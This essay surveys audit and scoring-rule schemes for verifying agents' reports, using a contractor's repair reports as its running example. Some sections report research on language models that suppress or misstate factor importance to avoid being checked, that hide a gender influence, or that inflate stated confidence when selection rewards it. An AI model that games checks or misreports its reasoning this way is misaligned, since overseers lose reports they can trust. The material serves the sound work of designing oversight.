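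Rewards, like fines, need a cap. If the principal could pay out more than he took, he could audit only one in a hundred reports of 2 and give each honest agent he audited a prize of 47.5. This would raise slightly more money, and rarer audits with larger prizes would raise slightly more still, so there would be no best scheme. Border and Sobel rule out such prizes because the principal's resources are limited and because agents would not believe that prizes above some size would be paid.

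In Border and Sobel's efficient schemes, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the principal never audits the highest report. In the home exam, the teacher checks higher reports more often, but in both cases the principal checks the reports that liars would want to make. If Border and Sobel's principal audits anyone at all, the poorest agents lose everything they own, whereas the weakest students in the home exam get more than they deserve. This is because the bandits care only about efficient collection, while the teacher has promised never to give a truthful student less than her due. A principal who wants to use refunds without such harsh results therefore has to set a floor on what honest agents receive. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, have since narrowed the set of efficient schemes that a principal needs to consider, without excluding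 the best ones.

Border and Sobel's agents care only about their average payoff. Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied taxpayers who may dislike risk, and a principal who wants to redistribute income rather than maximise revenue. They too concluded that it is generally best to audit some reports at random and to reward taxpayers whose reports prove true. But the rewards should be less extreme. As Border and Sobel explain, uncertain payments make agents who dislike risk worse off, so it is usually no longer efficient to take everything in advance or to give everything back. A tiny chance of a very large reward is also worth less to such agents, so a best scheme can exist even without a cap on rewards.

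*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) combines refunds with limited liability. Its main example is a regulator that gives out carbon permits and can audit only a fixed number of firms. A firm that asks for no more than its cutoff gets the cutoff without an audit. A firm that asks for more gets its full request if an audit confirms its need, nothing if an audit exposes a lie, and possibly less than it asked for if it isn't audited.

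Suppose the cutoff is 50 permits and a firm truthfully asks for 90. Under the home-exam rule, the regulator would audit 44% of such requests and grant the rest in full. If it can audit only 25% of them, it can give the unaudited firms 67 permits instead of 90. A firm that lies then has a 75% chance of getting 67 permits and a 25% chance of getting nothing, for an average of 50, which it could have had without lying. Brzustowski and Erlanson concede that this may look "blatantly unfair", because two equally honest firms can receive different amounts by chance. They compare it to the lotteries that some research funders use to award grants.

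The unfairness matters much less for an agent who files many reports than for a student who sits one exam. The company could pay the contractor $20 for a "not done", $30 for an unchecked "done" and $90 for a "done" that a check confirms. If it checks one "done" report in three, a false one earns $20 on average, no more than an honest "not done". The company then needs only 300 checks for the 900 finished repairs, compared with 540 when every "done" pays $50. An honest contractor earns $47,000 in total under either scheme, including $2,000 for the "not done" reports, and the total doesn't depend on which 300 reports the company checks.

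The contractor has to trust the company to pay the $90, because after a check the company would save money by paying less. Border and Sobel show that a principal who will take everything after an audit anyway gains nothing from auditing at random. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, reaches a similar result in a model without payments. Random inspections with rewards for honesty are optimal when the principal can fully commit to them, but are not part of its preferred outcome when it cannot. The company should therefore write the $90 into the contract before the work starts.

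## Scoring reports when the check is noisy

A severe penalty does not harm honest agents if only liars are caught. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) studies a principal who verifies claims before deciding on a policy and who gives every detected liar the worst available outcome. In practice, some honest agents are penalized too.

Suppose 1% of the company's checks on an honest contractor find a false report, because the engineer misread a test or the contractor wrongly believed the repair was finished. If the contractor forfeits its pay for the whole batch after one such finding, an honest contractor loses everything about 2% of the time with 2 checks, 18% with 20 and 39% with 50. Extra checks therefore reduce honest contractors' average pay, although they looked like a cheap safety margin when checks were exact. They still deter lying, because a liar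 faces the same risk of errors. But with 50 checks, an honest contractor would average only $605 for a $1,000 batch and might turn down the work.

The company could instead make 50 checks and deduct $40 for each one that fails. A lie that gains $2 then has a one in twenty chance of costing $40, so lying breaks even, and a slightly larger deduction would make it unprofitable. An honest contractor averages half a false alarm per batch, which costs it $20.

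If the company makes only 2 checks and withholds the whole batch's pay when either fails, false alarms also cost an honest contractor $20 on average. The two figures match because, however many checks the company makes, the average penalty for a false report has to be at least the $2 gain. With a 1% error rate, 1% of that penalty falls on each of the 1,000 honest reports. Making more checks and reducing the penalty to match replaces a 2% chance of losing the whole batch's pay with an occasional small deduction, but it takes 48 more hours of engineering time and doesn't lower the average cost of false alarms.

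A cheaper remedy is to have a second engineer recheck every apparent lie. If the two engineers' errors are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and an honest contractor facing 50 checks and the whole-batch penalty loses everything in only 0.5% of batches. But requiring both engineers to agree lets more lies through. If each spots 80% of lies, they will both spot only 64%, so in the example with a gain of $50 and a loss of $100, the company has to check 52% of reports instead of 42%. Rechecking also doesn't protect a contractor who made an honest mistake, since the report is false.

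The company therefore needs to know both how often its checks pass false reports and how often they fail true ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person questioning a language model and uses a similar pair of rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application has to supply its own figures, which the company could get by slipping repairs whose state it already knows into the engineer's queue.

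### Proper scoring rules

The problem is worse when the report is a number. A student with a competence of 0.8 will rarely score exactly 0.8 in a retake, so a teacher who penalises every shortfall will penalise many honest students. Meir and colleagues therefore relax one of their requirements when retakes are noisy, so that an honest student must get at least her competence on average, but not necessarily every time. They define competence as the student's average score and assume nothing else about the noise.

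A *proper scoring rule* avoids having to decide who lied. It is a formula that sets a payment, or here a grade, from the report r and the observed score s, so that the average payment is highest when r equals the true average of s. The rule is strictly proper if every other report brings less. One of the simplest is the quadratic rule:

R(r, s) = 2rs − r².

If t is the true average of s, the average payment is

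2rt − r² = t² − (r − t)².

The agent can't influence t², and (r − t)² is zero only when r = t, so the agent does best only by reporting honestly. A false report lowers the agent's expected score by the square of the misstatement, however noisy the retake is.

For example, suppose a student is equally likely to score 0.3 or 0.7 on the retake, so her competence is 0.5. If she reports 0.5, the rule gives her 0.05 when she scores 0.3 and 0.45 when she scores 0.7, for an average of 0.25. If she claims 0.8, she gets −0.16 or 0.48, for an average of 0.16. Exaggerating by 0.3 raises her reward by 0.03 when the retake goes well, but it lowers her average reward by 0.09, the square of the exaggeration.

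The same rule works for yes-or-no facts if the agent reports a probability. A contractor who thinks a repair has a 90% chance of passing the tests does best by saying so, and the company no longer has to treat honest doubt as a lie.

The principal can use other rules, such as the logarithmic rule, which scores the agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, an agent who is certain and wrong faces an infinite loss. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, point out that an agent may not have enough money to pay. They use a version of the quadratic rule, known as Brier's rule, because its payments stay within fixed limits.

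All of these rules assume that the agent cares only about its average score. Under the quadratic rule above, a higher report also spreads out the student's possible grades, so a student who dislikes risk has a reason to understate her competence.

### Why the teacher cannot score only the students she checks

Suppose the teacher retests each student with probability p and grades those students by the quadratic rule. Everyone else gets the grade they claimed. A student who exaggerates by d then gains d if she isn't checked and loses only d² if she is. When d is small, d² is far smaller still, so a little exaggeration always pays. The most profitable amount is

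d = (1 − p)/(2p).

If the teacher checks 90% of the class, students exaggerate by about 0.06. If she checks half, they exaggerate by 0.5, and if she checks 20%, everyone claims a perfect score.

Checking higher claims more often does not solve this. Meir and colleagues show in an appendix that if unchecked students get what they claim, the scheme is truthful only if the teacher checks everyone. The problem starts with the weakest students, because a student with competence near zero who claims truthfully gets almost nothing whether or not the teacher checks her. A somewhat higher chance of a check therefore does not give her a reason to claim less.

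### Applying the rule on average

The teacher can instead choose the checked and unchecked grades together, so that their average follows the scoring rule. The simplest scheme that Meir and colleagues offer does this as follows:

- a student who claims r has to retake the exam with probability r;
- if she isn't checked, her grade is r + 1/4;
- if she is checked and scores s, her grade is 2s − 3/4, whatever she claimed.

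The average grade of a student with competence t is then

(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 2rt − r² + 1/4,

which is the quadratic rule plus a constant. A student with a competence of 0.5 who reports it honestly gets 0.75 half the time and an average of 0.25 the other half, so she averages 0.50. If she claims 0.8, her unchecked grade rises to 1.05, but she gets it only 20% of the time, and her average falls to 0.41.

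The claim affects a checked student only by making the check more likely. The teacher never has to accuse anyone of lying. Nobody gains by failing on purpose, since a better retake always brings a better grade. But two honest students with the same competence of 0.5 might receive 0.75 and −0.15, because one wasn't checked and the other had a bad day and scored 0.3 on the retake.

The extra 1/4 ensures that no honest student averages less than her competence. With it, the bias is (t − 1/2)², which is zero for a student in the middle and 0.25 for the weakest and strongest. If competence is evenly spread, the teacher checks half the class and the average bias is 0.083. If retakes were exact, the cutoff scheme could check only 11% of the class and have the same average bias and the same maximum fine of 3/4.

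A polynomial version reduces the bias. The teacher chooses a whole number k and a number θ between 0 and 1, and checks a claim of r with probability θ × r^(1/k). (The linear scheme is the case where both are 1.) An honest student then averages t^(1 + 1/k) + a, where a = k^k/(k + 1)^(k + 1) is also the largest bias. Raising k brings the average grade closer to competence, and lowering θ reduces the number of checks without changing the bias. The price is the fine, because the lowest possible grade is

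a − 1/(k × θ^(k + 1)).

With evenly spread competence, the figures are:

| k | Average bias | Checked, θ = 1 | Lowest grade, θ = 1 | Checked, θ = 0.5 | Lowest grade, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 50% | −0.75 | 25% | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 67% | −0.35 | 33% | −3.85 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 80% | −0.17 | 40% | −7.9 |
| 9 | 0.012 | 90% | −0.07 | 45% | −114 |

In theory, a teacher who could impose any fine could bring both bias and the share of students she checks as close to zero as she liked, but in practice the grades soon become meaningless. With k at 2 and θ at 0.5, a perfect student who tells the truth gets 3.15 if she isn't checked and −0.85 if she is, even after a perfect retake.

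### Scaling up the discrepancy

A simpler rule appears to do better on these measures. The teacher checks every student with the same probability p and gives unchecked students the grade they claim. A checked student's grade is

r + (s − r)/p.

When the chance of a check is one in three, the teacher triples any difference between the claim and the retake, in either direction. A student's average grade is r + p × (t − r)/p = t, so it equals her competence whatever she claims.

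The lowest possible grade is 1 − 1/p. If the teacher checks a third of the class, that is −2, compared with −3.85 for the polynomial scheme that checks the same number and leaves some bias. A perfect student with a perfect retake gets 1 whether or not the teacher checks her. (The teacher does have to allow grades above 1 for students who do better than they claimed.)

The weakness is that students do exactly as well by lying as by being honest. To make honesty the better choice, the teacher can subtract (s − r)² from each checked grade. With p at one third, exaggerating by 0.3 then lowers a student's grade by 0.03 on average, and the lowest possible grade falls to −3. Honest students also lose a little because their retake scores vary. Their average loss is never more than p/4, and the teacher can add that amount back to everyone's grade.

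A company can do the same with invoices. If it checks 50 of 1,000 and finds an average overcharge of $3, it deducts $3,000 from the total. It must also pay the contractor extra when the average is an undercharge. If the company corrects only overcharges, an honest contractor loses money to errors in the checks and never gets any back, and the contractor can recover some of that loss by padding its bills.

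These schemes all need fines, or at least grades below zero. Meir and colleagues conjecture that when a teacher can't give grades below zero, no valid scheme beats retesting some students at random and giving the rest full marks. If competence is spread evenly, retesting a random half of the class this way leaves an average bias of 0.25.

The conjecture seems to be false as stated. Suppose the teacher gives 0.5 to everyone who claims 0.5 or less, and retests everyone else and gives them their new score. A student below 0.5 would get a lower grade on average by claiming more than 0.5, and so would a student above 0.5 by claiming 0.5 or less. Nobody's grade can fall below zero. The teacher still retests half the class, but the average bias is only 0.125. With exact retakes she could get the same bias by retesting 15.3% of the class, so noise more than triples the number of retakes. Whether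 a better scheme exists is still open.

### Exact answers from one check

Scoring rules can also make an exact answer the agent's best choice when the principal checks almost nothing. Azar and Micali consider a *verifier* with little computing power who pays a powerful, self-interested *prover* to solve a problem. In their main example, the verifier has a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and wants to know how many of the 2^n possible assignments make it true. The procedure has three steps:

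1. The prover states a number, and the verifier divides it by 2^n to get a share, u.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and works out whether it makes the formula true. If it does, b is 1, and otherwise b is 0.
3. The verifier pays the prover 2 − 2(b − u)², which is Brier's rule plus 2, so that the payment is never negative.

The chance that b is 1 equals the true share, so the prover's average payment is highest when u is exactly right. The verifier trusts the answer without confirming it, only because any other answer would lower the prover's average payment. Azar and Micali call this a *rational proof*.

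The company could use the same method to learn how many of the 1,000 repairs are finished. The contractor reports only the total, and the company opens one repair at random and pays $1,000 × (1 − (b − u)²). If 900 repairs are finished, the contractor's average loss from overstating the total is:

| Reported total | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 901 | $0.001 |
| 910 | $0.10 |
| 950 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 | $10 |

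Measuring the total exactly requires checking all 1,000 repairs. With one check, the payment rule still makes reporting the exact total optimal, but the contractor loses only a tenth of a cent by overstating it by one. If each extra repair claimed is worth even one cent to the contractor elsewhere, its best choice is to overstate the total by 5.

Chen, McCauley and Singh address this weakness in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018). They observe that an honest prover may earn only "a fraction of a cent more" than a dishonest one, and that a real service provider may not bother with so little. The *reward gap* is the least that a wrong answer can cost the prover. It grows in proportion to the budget, so the company would have to offer up to $1 million to make a one-repair error cost the contractor $1.

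If the company averages the scores from more checks and keeps the budget at $1,000, the contractor's pay depends less on luck, but the gap does not widen. With one check, a contractor who honestly reports 900 gets $990 if the company opens a finished repair and $190 if it opens an unfinished one. The standard deviation of the contractor's pay is $240 with one check and about $54 with twenty. To widen the gap by checking more, the company has to attach a separate payment to each check. On average, 100 checks worth up to $1,000 each have the same effect as one worth up to $100,000.

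It is much cheaper to ask the contractor for a list of finished repairs instead of a total, and to open one of the 1,000 repairs at random. If the contractor loses $1,000 when the company finds a false entry, each false entry costs $1 on average, a thousand times as much as overstating the total by one. By opening a single repair, the company can prove a list entry false, but it can almost never prove a total wrong. However, the list brings back false alarms, which cost an honest contractor $10 on average at a 1% error rate.

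Chen and colleagues also design proofs with larger gaps. These are hard to achieve when the verifier reads only a tiny part of the problem, so their strongest proofs let it read everything but restrict its memory and use of randomness. They also show that some rational proofs with a large enough gap can become ordinary *interactive proofs*, in which the verifier makes no payments and will probably reject a false claim whatever the prover wants.

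*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops interactive proofs of this kind for checking a single AI model, including on tasks that rely on human judgment. One version tolerates wrong judgments, as long as changing a small fraction of them would not change the final answer. The question of whether at least half of the repairs are finished meets this condition, unless the true number is close to half. An exact count of finished repairs does not, because one wrong judgment changes it.

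## Choosing which reports to check

The simplest method is to give every report the same chance of being checked. The company could instead check more of the reports that the agent would gain the most from lying about, or more of those that the agent marks as important or uncertain. Equal chances are hard to beat when the agent would gain the same amount from any lie, but when the gains differ, checking more of the reports with the most to gain saves work. Using the agent's marks can also save work, but only while the agent has no reason to change them, and it often does have a reason because it wants to avoid being checked.

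### Equal chances when every lie earns the same

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) studies agencies that use a published score to decide who gets a resource, such as a loan. The score combines official records with what applicants report about themselves. In the simpler version, everyone who scores above a fixed threshold gets the resource, which is worth 1. The agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and anyone it catches lying loses the resource and pays a fine, c. An honest applicant below the threshold gets nothing, so the gain G from lying is 1 and the loss L is c. Lying therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of an audit reaches 1/(1 + c).

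The agency should not audit reports that must be true, and it should always audit reports that cannot be true. The remaining reports above the threshold are *suspicious*, because an applicant with the same official records could really be below it. Estornell and colleagues prove that auditing all suspicious reports with equal probability minimizes the most that any applicant can gain by lying. If the agency audited half of the applicants who claim an illness and a tenth of those who claim an eviction, liars would claim an eviction. Moving audits from illness claims to eviction claims would make the best lie less profitable until the two rates were equal.

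Leaving out the reports that must be true can considerably reduce the fine needed to deter lying. Suppose 100 applicants are above the threshold and official records already confirm the reports of 40. If the agency spreads 20 audits over all 100, it needs a fine of four times the value of the resource. If it spreads them over the other 60, it needs a fine of only twice the value. With a complicated score, working out which reports must be true can be computationally intractable (NP-hard), but the policy is easy to apply whenever the agency can do this quickly.

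The problem is harder when the agency has a fixed number of places, k, and gives them to the applicants with the k highest scores. The gain from a lie then depends on everyone else's report, and finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. Estornell and colleagues show that if the agency spreads B audits equally over the winners, the largest gain from lying exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k, or equals that value if the bound is negative.

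The guarantee is weak when audits are scarce. With 100 places, 20 audits and a fine equal to the value of a place, it allows a gain from lying of up to 0.6 of a place more than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, three applicants compete for two places and the agency has one audit. Hardly anyone truly scores any points, so a winner may have none, and auditing a winner who claims none is useless. The agency can completely remove the incentive to lie by auditing whoever claims points. If it instead audits the two winners with equal probability and imposes no fine, a lie can still be worth about half a place. But auditing the winners equally is optimal if the agency wants honesty to be as safe as possible whatever the other applicants do.

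Estornell and colleagues prove that calculating whether the best policy makes everyone honest is intractable in general, even when the policy is known and there are only two applicants. Simulation gives a good estimate if the agency can quickly work out the lowest score that each applicant might truly have. Under a threshold, the agency needs to know only the share of applicants whose reports will be suspicious. With 1,000 applicants, 250 audits and 60% of reports suspicious, the agency audits a liar about 42% of the time, so the fine must be at least 1.4 times the value of the resource to deter lying.

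### More checks where a lie earns more

Suppose that the contractor's repairs have different prices, fixed in the contract, and that an honest "not done" pays $10. A false "done" costs the contractor $200 if the company finds it, including the return of the payment. A lie about a repair with price v is then worth v − 200p on average, so the company has to check at least (v − 10)/200 of the "done" reports at that price. For 1,000 such reports, this gives:

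| Price of the repair | "Done" reports | Check probability | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| $50 | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| $100 | 100 | 45% | 45 |

The company makes 135 checks. If it checked all reports at the same rate, it would need a rate of 45% to deter the most profitable lie, which would take 450 checks.

Das and colleagues derive this rule for agents who can claim to be any of several types. The audit probability for a claim is (pay − u)/penalty, where u is what a lie is still worth after allowing for audits. If u is the same for every claim, an agent gains nothing by choosing a lie that is audited less often, because that lie also pays less, by exactly the amount it saves in expected penalties. The home-exam teacher relies on the same balance when she checks higher scores more often.

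Scaling the penalty to the price has some of the same effect. If the penalty for a detected lie is four times the price of the repair, the required rates are 12.5%, 20% and 22.5%. A single rate for everyone then needs 225 checks, compared with about 158 for separate rates.

If the budget is too small to deter every lie, the right policy depends on whether liars can choose what to claim. To minimise the largest gain from lying, Das and colleagues raise the audit rate on the most profitable claim until lying there is worth no more than the next most profitable lie, then raise the rates on both, and so on. When every successful lie pays the same, this method checks all claims at the same rate, as Estornell and colleagues do. With 60 checks, the company would check about 34% of the $100 repairs, 9% of the $50 repairs and none of the others. The most profitable lie would be worth $32.50, compared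 with $88 if the company spread the same checks evenly.

A benefits agency should do this, because applicants can pick whichever bracket pays best. But the contractor cannot turn a $20 repair into a $100 one, and the policy leaves a lie at every price worth more than the $10 for honesty. A contractor who cares only about average profit would lie about every unfinished repair. The company would do better to spend 45 checks on the $100 repairs and the other 15 on half of the $20 repairs, which would deter lies in 400 of the 1,000 reports. (As before, it needs slightly higher rates to make honesty strictly better.)

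### When many agents lie at once

With a fixed budget, an agent's chance of being audited also depends on how many others make the same claim. Das and colleagues therefore design for the worst case. If more than one pattern of reporting is stable, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own report, they assume the agents will settle on the one that is worst for the principal.

In their example with a low and a high claim, applicants stop gaining by lying when the principal audits a quarter of high claims. Suppose there are 100 applicants and 50 qualify for the high payment. If everyone is honest, 13 audits are enough to keep them honest. But if the other 50 also claim the high payment, 13 audits cover only 13% of the claims, and all 50 gain by lying. Both patterns are stable. This scheme would pass a test, such as Estornell and colleagues', of whether one applicant would gain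 by lying while everyone else is honest.

Das and colleagues prove that with up to 25 audits, no policy can rule out the pattern in which everyone claims the high payment. With more than 25, the principal can rule it out by basing the number of audits on the number of high claims. It audits a quarter of high claims, or slightly more, as long as their number is what honest reporting would produce. If there are more, it uses all its audits on high claims. The principal makes only about 13 audits when everyone is honest, but it must be able to make 26.

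When the principal can buy any number of audits at a fixed price each, it can announce a fixed audit rate for each claim and do just as well as with any policy that adapts to the reports. This is because agents care only about the audit rates they end up facing, and a principal who can always pay for more audits can promise those rates directly. The result requires that penalties grow no faster than payments, in percentage terms, from one claim to the next. Taking back the payment and adding a flat fine meets this condition. If the mix of applicants is unknown and changes from round to round, the principal can learn fixed rates that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed rates in hindsight.

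When audits cost money, it can be best to let some people lie. In simulations by Das and colleagues, a principal facing mostly high-paying types lets the rest claim the top payment too, because auditing so many honest claims would cost more than the lies. As the number of categories increased from 2 to 200, the results improved quickly and then levelled off, so a company probably needs only a moderate number of price bands. Their theory assumes exact audits and a very large number of agents, and they leave noisy audits and small groups to future work.

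### Why checking what seems important rewards silence

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* shows how a reviewer with little time can go wrong by checking whatever the agent reports as most important, which is the natural choice. In the paper, a language model answers a question and then rates each part of the input, or *factor*, from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. In a question about which of two candidates a manager is more likely to hire, the factors include the candidates' race and gender, their punctuality and their experience. A verifier checks a factor by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that a replacement changes the answer.

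If the model reports r and the verifier finds that a share D of n replacements change the answer, the model scores −(r − D)². On average, this comes to

−(r − Δ)² − Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term is noise from testing only a few replacements, and the model cannot affect it. If the chance of a check does not depend on the report, this is a proper scoring rule, and the model does best only by reporting honestly.

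Now suppose the verifier checks each factor with probability proportional to its reported importance. An unchecked factor scores zero, which is also the best possible score for a checked one, so a check can only lower the model's score. For example, if a question has five factors, two of which change the answer half the time, and the verifier checks one factor with three replacements, an honest model loses 0.083 on average, entirely because of noise. A model that reports zero importance for every factor is never checked, so it loses nothing.

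A real verifier might still use its checks if the model reported zero importance for every factor. But the model could instead report slight importance for one irrelevant factor, and all the checks would go to that factor.

The incentive to suppress reports depends on the noise. In the hiring example, every factor changes the answer either always or never, so an honest report loses nothing and ties with silence. This contradicts the paper's claim that a rational agent would suppress everything in that example too.

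Giving the agent a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checks stops it from staying silent but leads it to exaggerate. If the bonus is B, a factor with no influence that the agent rates at r earns B − r² when checked, so any rating between zero and the square root of B earns a positive reward. With the bonus used in the paper, a rational agent rates irrelevant factors at about 0.39.

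The paper tests these predictions on a simulated agent that searches for the highest-scoring report, using influence estimates from 4,000 model answers:

| How the verifier chooses factors | Suppressed | Inflated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| The same, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independently of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

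The 63.1% in the first row probably overstates how honest the agent still is. With the bonus, the agent inflates exactly the same share of factors, namely those with no influence. So the "truthful" reports in the first row seem to be almost all zeros for factors whose true influence is zero, and the agent seems to have hidden nearly every factor that did have influence.

### How large the floor has to be

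The paper's remedy is to reserve a share α of the checks as a *floor*, which the verifier spreads evenly over all factors regardless of what the model reports. The verifier still allocates the rest by reported importance, and the total number of checks stays the same. With a 10% floor, the simulated agent reports about 98% of factors truthfully under all three scoring rules tested.

A 10% floor is not always enough. The paper gives a formula for the smallest floor that makes honesty better than complete silence, and in the five-factor example that floor is 45%. Ten per cent probably works so well in the simulation because each influence estimate comes from three replacements and can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. At 0 and 1 the calculation contains no noise, so the agent has no reason to hide. More careful checks also lower the required floor. Using 30 replacements per check instead of 3 reduces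 it from 45% to 8% in the five-factor example.

The theorem compares honesty only with complete silence. The paper reports that honesty also beat every partial distortion tested with a floor of 10% or more, but small distortions can still score better than honesty. In the five-factor example with a 50% floor, the model scores highest when it rates each of the three irrelevant factors at about 0.09, because these small claims draw checks away from the two factors where noise is harmful. A floor therefore makes reporting nearly truthful in general, but under this scoring rule only checks chosen entirely independently of the reports guarantee exact honesty.

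Rescaling the scores can close the remaining gap. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the score from each check by the probability of that check. A factor checked 5% of the time then counts twenty times as much when checked, so its average effect on the score is the same as if the verifier always checked it. Zhou and colleagues fix the probabilities before the agent reports, using only public information. For an agent that cares only about its average score, the same algebra works even if the probabilities depend on the report, as long as none is zero.

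The drawback is that scores vary widely. In the five-factor example with a 10% floor, a factor rated at zero has a 2% chance of being checked, so its score has to be multiplied by 50. A principal with a cap on punishment may not be able to apply so large a multiplier, and a risk-averse agent would again have a reason to influence which factors are checked.

### How real models responded

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* also tests five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on four sets of questions, covering social bias, arithmetic and two kinds of reasoning from evidence. Each model saw a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one, all zeros and all high ratings, and a description of how the verifier would choose what to check. When the menu gave the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose all zeros under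 proportional checking and the truthful report under report-independent checking. When the menu left out the expected rewards, they adapted much less to the checking rule and chose the truthful report far less often.

The models switched almost perfectly when the prompt showed the rewards, but it also told them to pick the option with the highest reward, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. The version without rewards is closer to real use, and it suggests that these models seldom work out the incentive from a description of the rule. In a third test, where the models played repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, proportional checking led to more suppression, most clearly in the two strongest models over 20 rounds. The paper treats this as evidence only of the effect's direction. But training also gives a model feedback over many rounds, so a model that responds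 weakly to the incentive in a single prompt may still learn to respond to it when trained on these scores.

A floor is useful even if the model isn't reporting strategically. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated gender at zero, but its answer changed when the verifier altered the candidates' gender. Nobody had offered it a reward for hiding gender's influence. Proportional checking would have missed this case because it never checks a rating of zero.

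### Checking by confidence

Checking the reports an agent is least confident in seems likely to find more false ones than checking at random, since an honest agent's mistakes should be concentrated where it is unsure. Suppose the agent marks 100 of its 1,000 reports as doubtful, and 30% of those are false, compared with 3% of the rest. Fifty checks on the doubtful reports would find about 15 false ones, while 50 random checks would find about 3.

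Concentrating checks on doubtful reports works worse than checking at random if the false reports are mainly among the confident ones. A deliberate liar will express confidence in its false reports, and if it marks every one as certain, a company that checks only doubtful reports will never check any of them. An honest contractor also learns not to admit doubt if admitting it leads to more checks and more false alarms.

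An agent's confidence can be a poor guide to which reports need checking, even when the agent isn't lying. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex assessed finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. They predicted success 73% of the time on average, but the true rate was 35%. With an agent this overconfident, many failures will be among the reports it is sure about. Its confidence may still be of some use, because an agent that overrates all its work might still rank it correctly.

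Agents exaggerate their confidence more when they have an incentive to. Zhou and colleagues had language-model agents restate their confidence when the most confident would be selected. Their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request to restate it. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy cut the increase to 0.070. For an agent just below the cutoff, a tiny exaggeration is enough to be selected and adds very little to the penalty, which grows with the square of the exaggeration.

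If the company wants to estimate the share of false reports, it can use confidence more safely, as long as it still samples every confidence level. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped a model's exam answers by stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. When the number of checks in each group matched the group's size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so the grouping saved some checks. When every group got the same number of checks, the error was 4.56 points, about what 75 random checks would give, because most of the checks went to rare confidence levels.

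It is safer to choose which reports to check using signals that the agent does not supply. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) ranked an agent's actions by how confident a second model was in them, and checked one action in each sequence. On one set of tasks, this repaired a planted error 92% of the time, compared with 42% for a random check. On another, it did so 65% of the time, compared with 40%. However, the experimenters planted those errors, and an agent that could learn what the second model rates as plausible might write its false reports to match.

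### Keep a floor and target the rest

The company can skip reports that nobody could profit from falsifying. It should give every other report a minimum chance of being checked, regardless of what the contractor writes, and if possible that chance should be high enough to deter lying by itself. The company can then choose where to use its remaining checks based on the price of the repair, facts it knew before the report arrived, or a signal the contractor can't control.

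In the earlier example, where one proven lie costs the contractor the pay for 100 reports, randomly checking 20 of 1,000 reports is enough to deter lying. Suppose the company can check 60. If checks are exact, the company can choose the other 40 however it likes, including by the contractor's own marks, because extra checks make lying even less attractive and don't reduce an honest contractor's pay. The company should record the results of the 20 random checks separately, since only those come from a random sample of all the reports.

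If checks sometimes wrongly find true reports false, the 40 targeted checks give even an honest contractor a reason to avoid attention. The company can weaken that reason by having a second engineer confirm any apparent lie that a targeted check finds, and by making it safe to admit doubt. For example, it could let the contractor mark a few repairs as uncertain, check all of them, and pay according to what the engineer finds, with no penalty. The contractor would then gain nothing by marking a false "done" as uncertain. The company would have to limit the number of marks, or the contractor could leave all the checking to the company's engineers.

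## Paying for effort as well as honesty

The contractor in the earlier examples already knows whether it has finished a repair. Suppose the company hires a reviewer, a person or an AI model, to say whether each of the 1,000 repairs works. The reviewer can't know until it opens the code and runs the tests, so it may be tempted to save effort by guessing. Students who grade one another's essays have the same choice, and much of the research on this problem is motivated by peer grading.

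### When effort pays

The company pays a flat fee for each verdict it doesn't check. With probability p, it has an engineer examine the repair, and the reviewer's pay then depends on whether the two verdicts match. The flat fee is the same whether or not the reviewer looked, so it doesn't affect the choice. If looking costs the reviewer c, effort is worth its cost when

p × (average score with effort − best average score without it) ≥ c.

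Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) derive this condition in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. The condition is the same as the earlier deterrence inequality, except that the gain from cheating is the effort the agent saves.

Suppose a review takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer earns $50 when a checked verdict matches the engineer's. If 80% of the repairs work, a reviewer who says "works" every time without looking is right 80% of the time, while a careful reviewer is right 90% of the time. Effort therefore adds 10% of $50, or $5, to the average payment for a checked verdict, so the company has to check 40% of the verdicts to cover the $2. If the engineer is also right only 90% of the time, the careful reviewer matches the engineer's verdict 82% of the time and the guesser 74%. Effort then adds $4, and the company has to check half the verdicts.

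The $50 reward is 25 times the cost of a review, but a reviewer who guesses also earns most of it on average. If 90% of the repairs worked, a reviewer who always answered "works" without looking would match the engineer as often as a careful reviewer, and no amount of checking would make effort worthwhile. Paying only for matches therefore fails to encourage effort when faults are rare, which is often when a company most needs someone to look for them.

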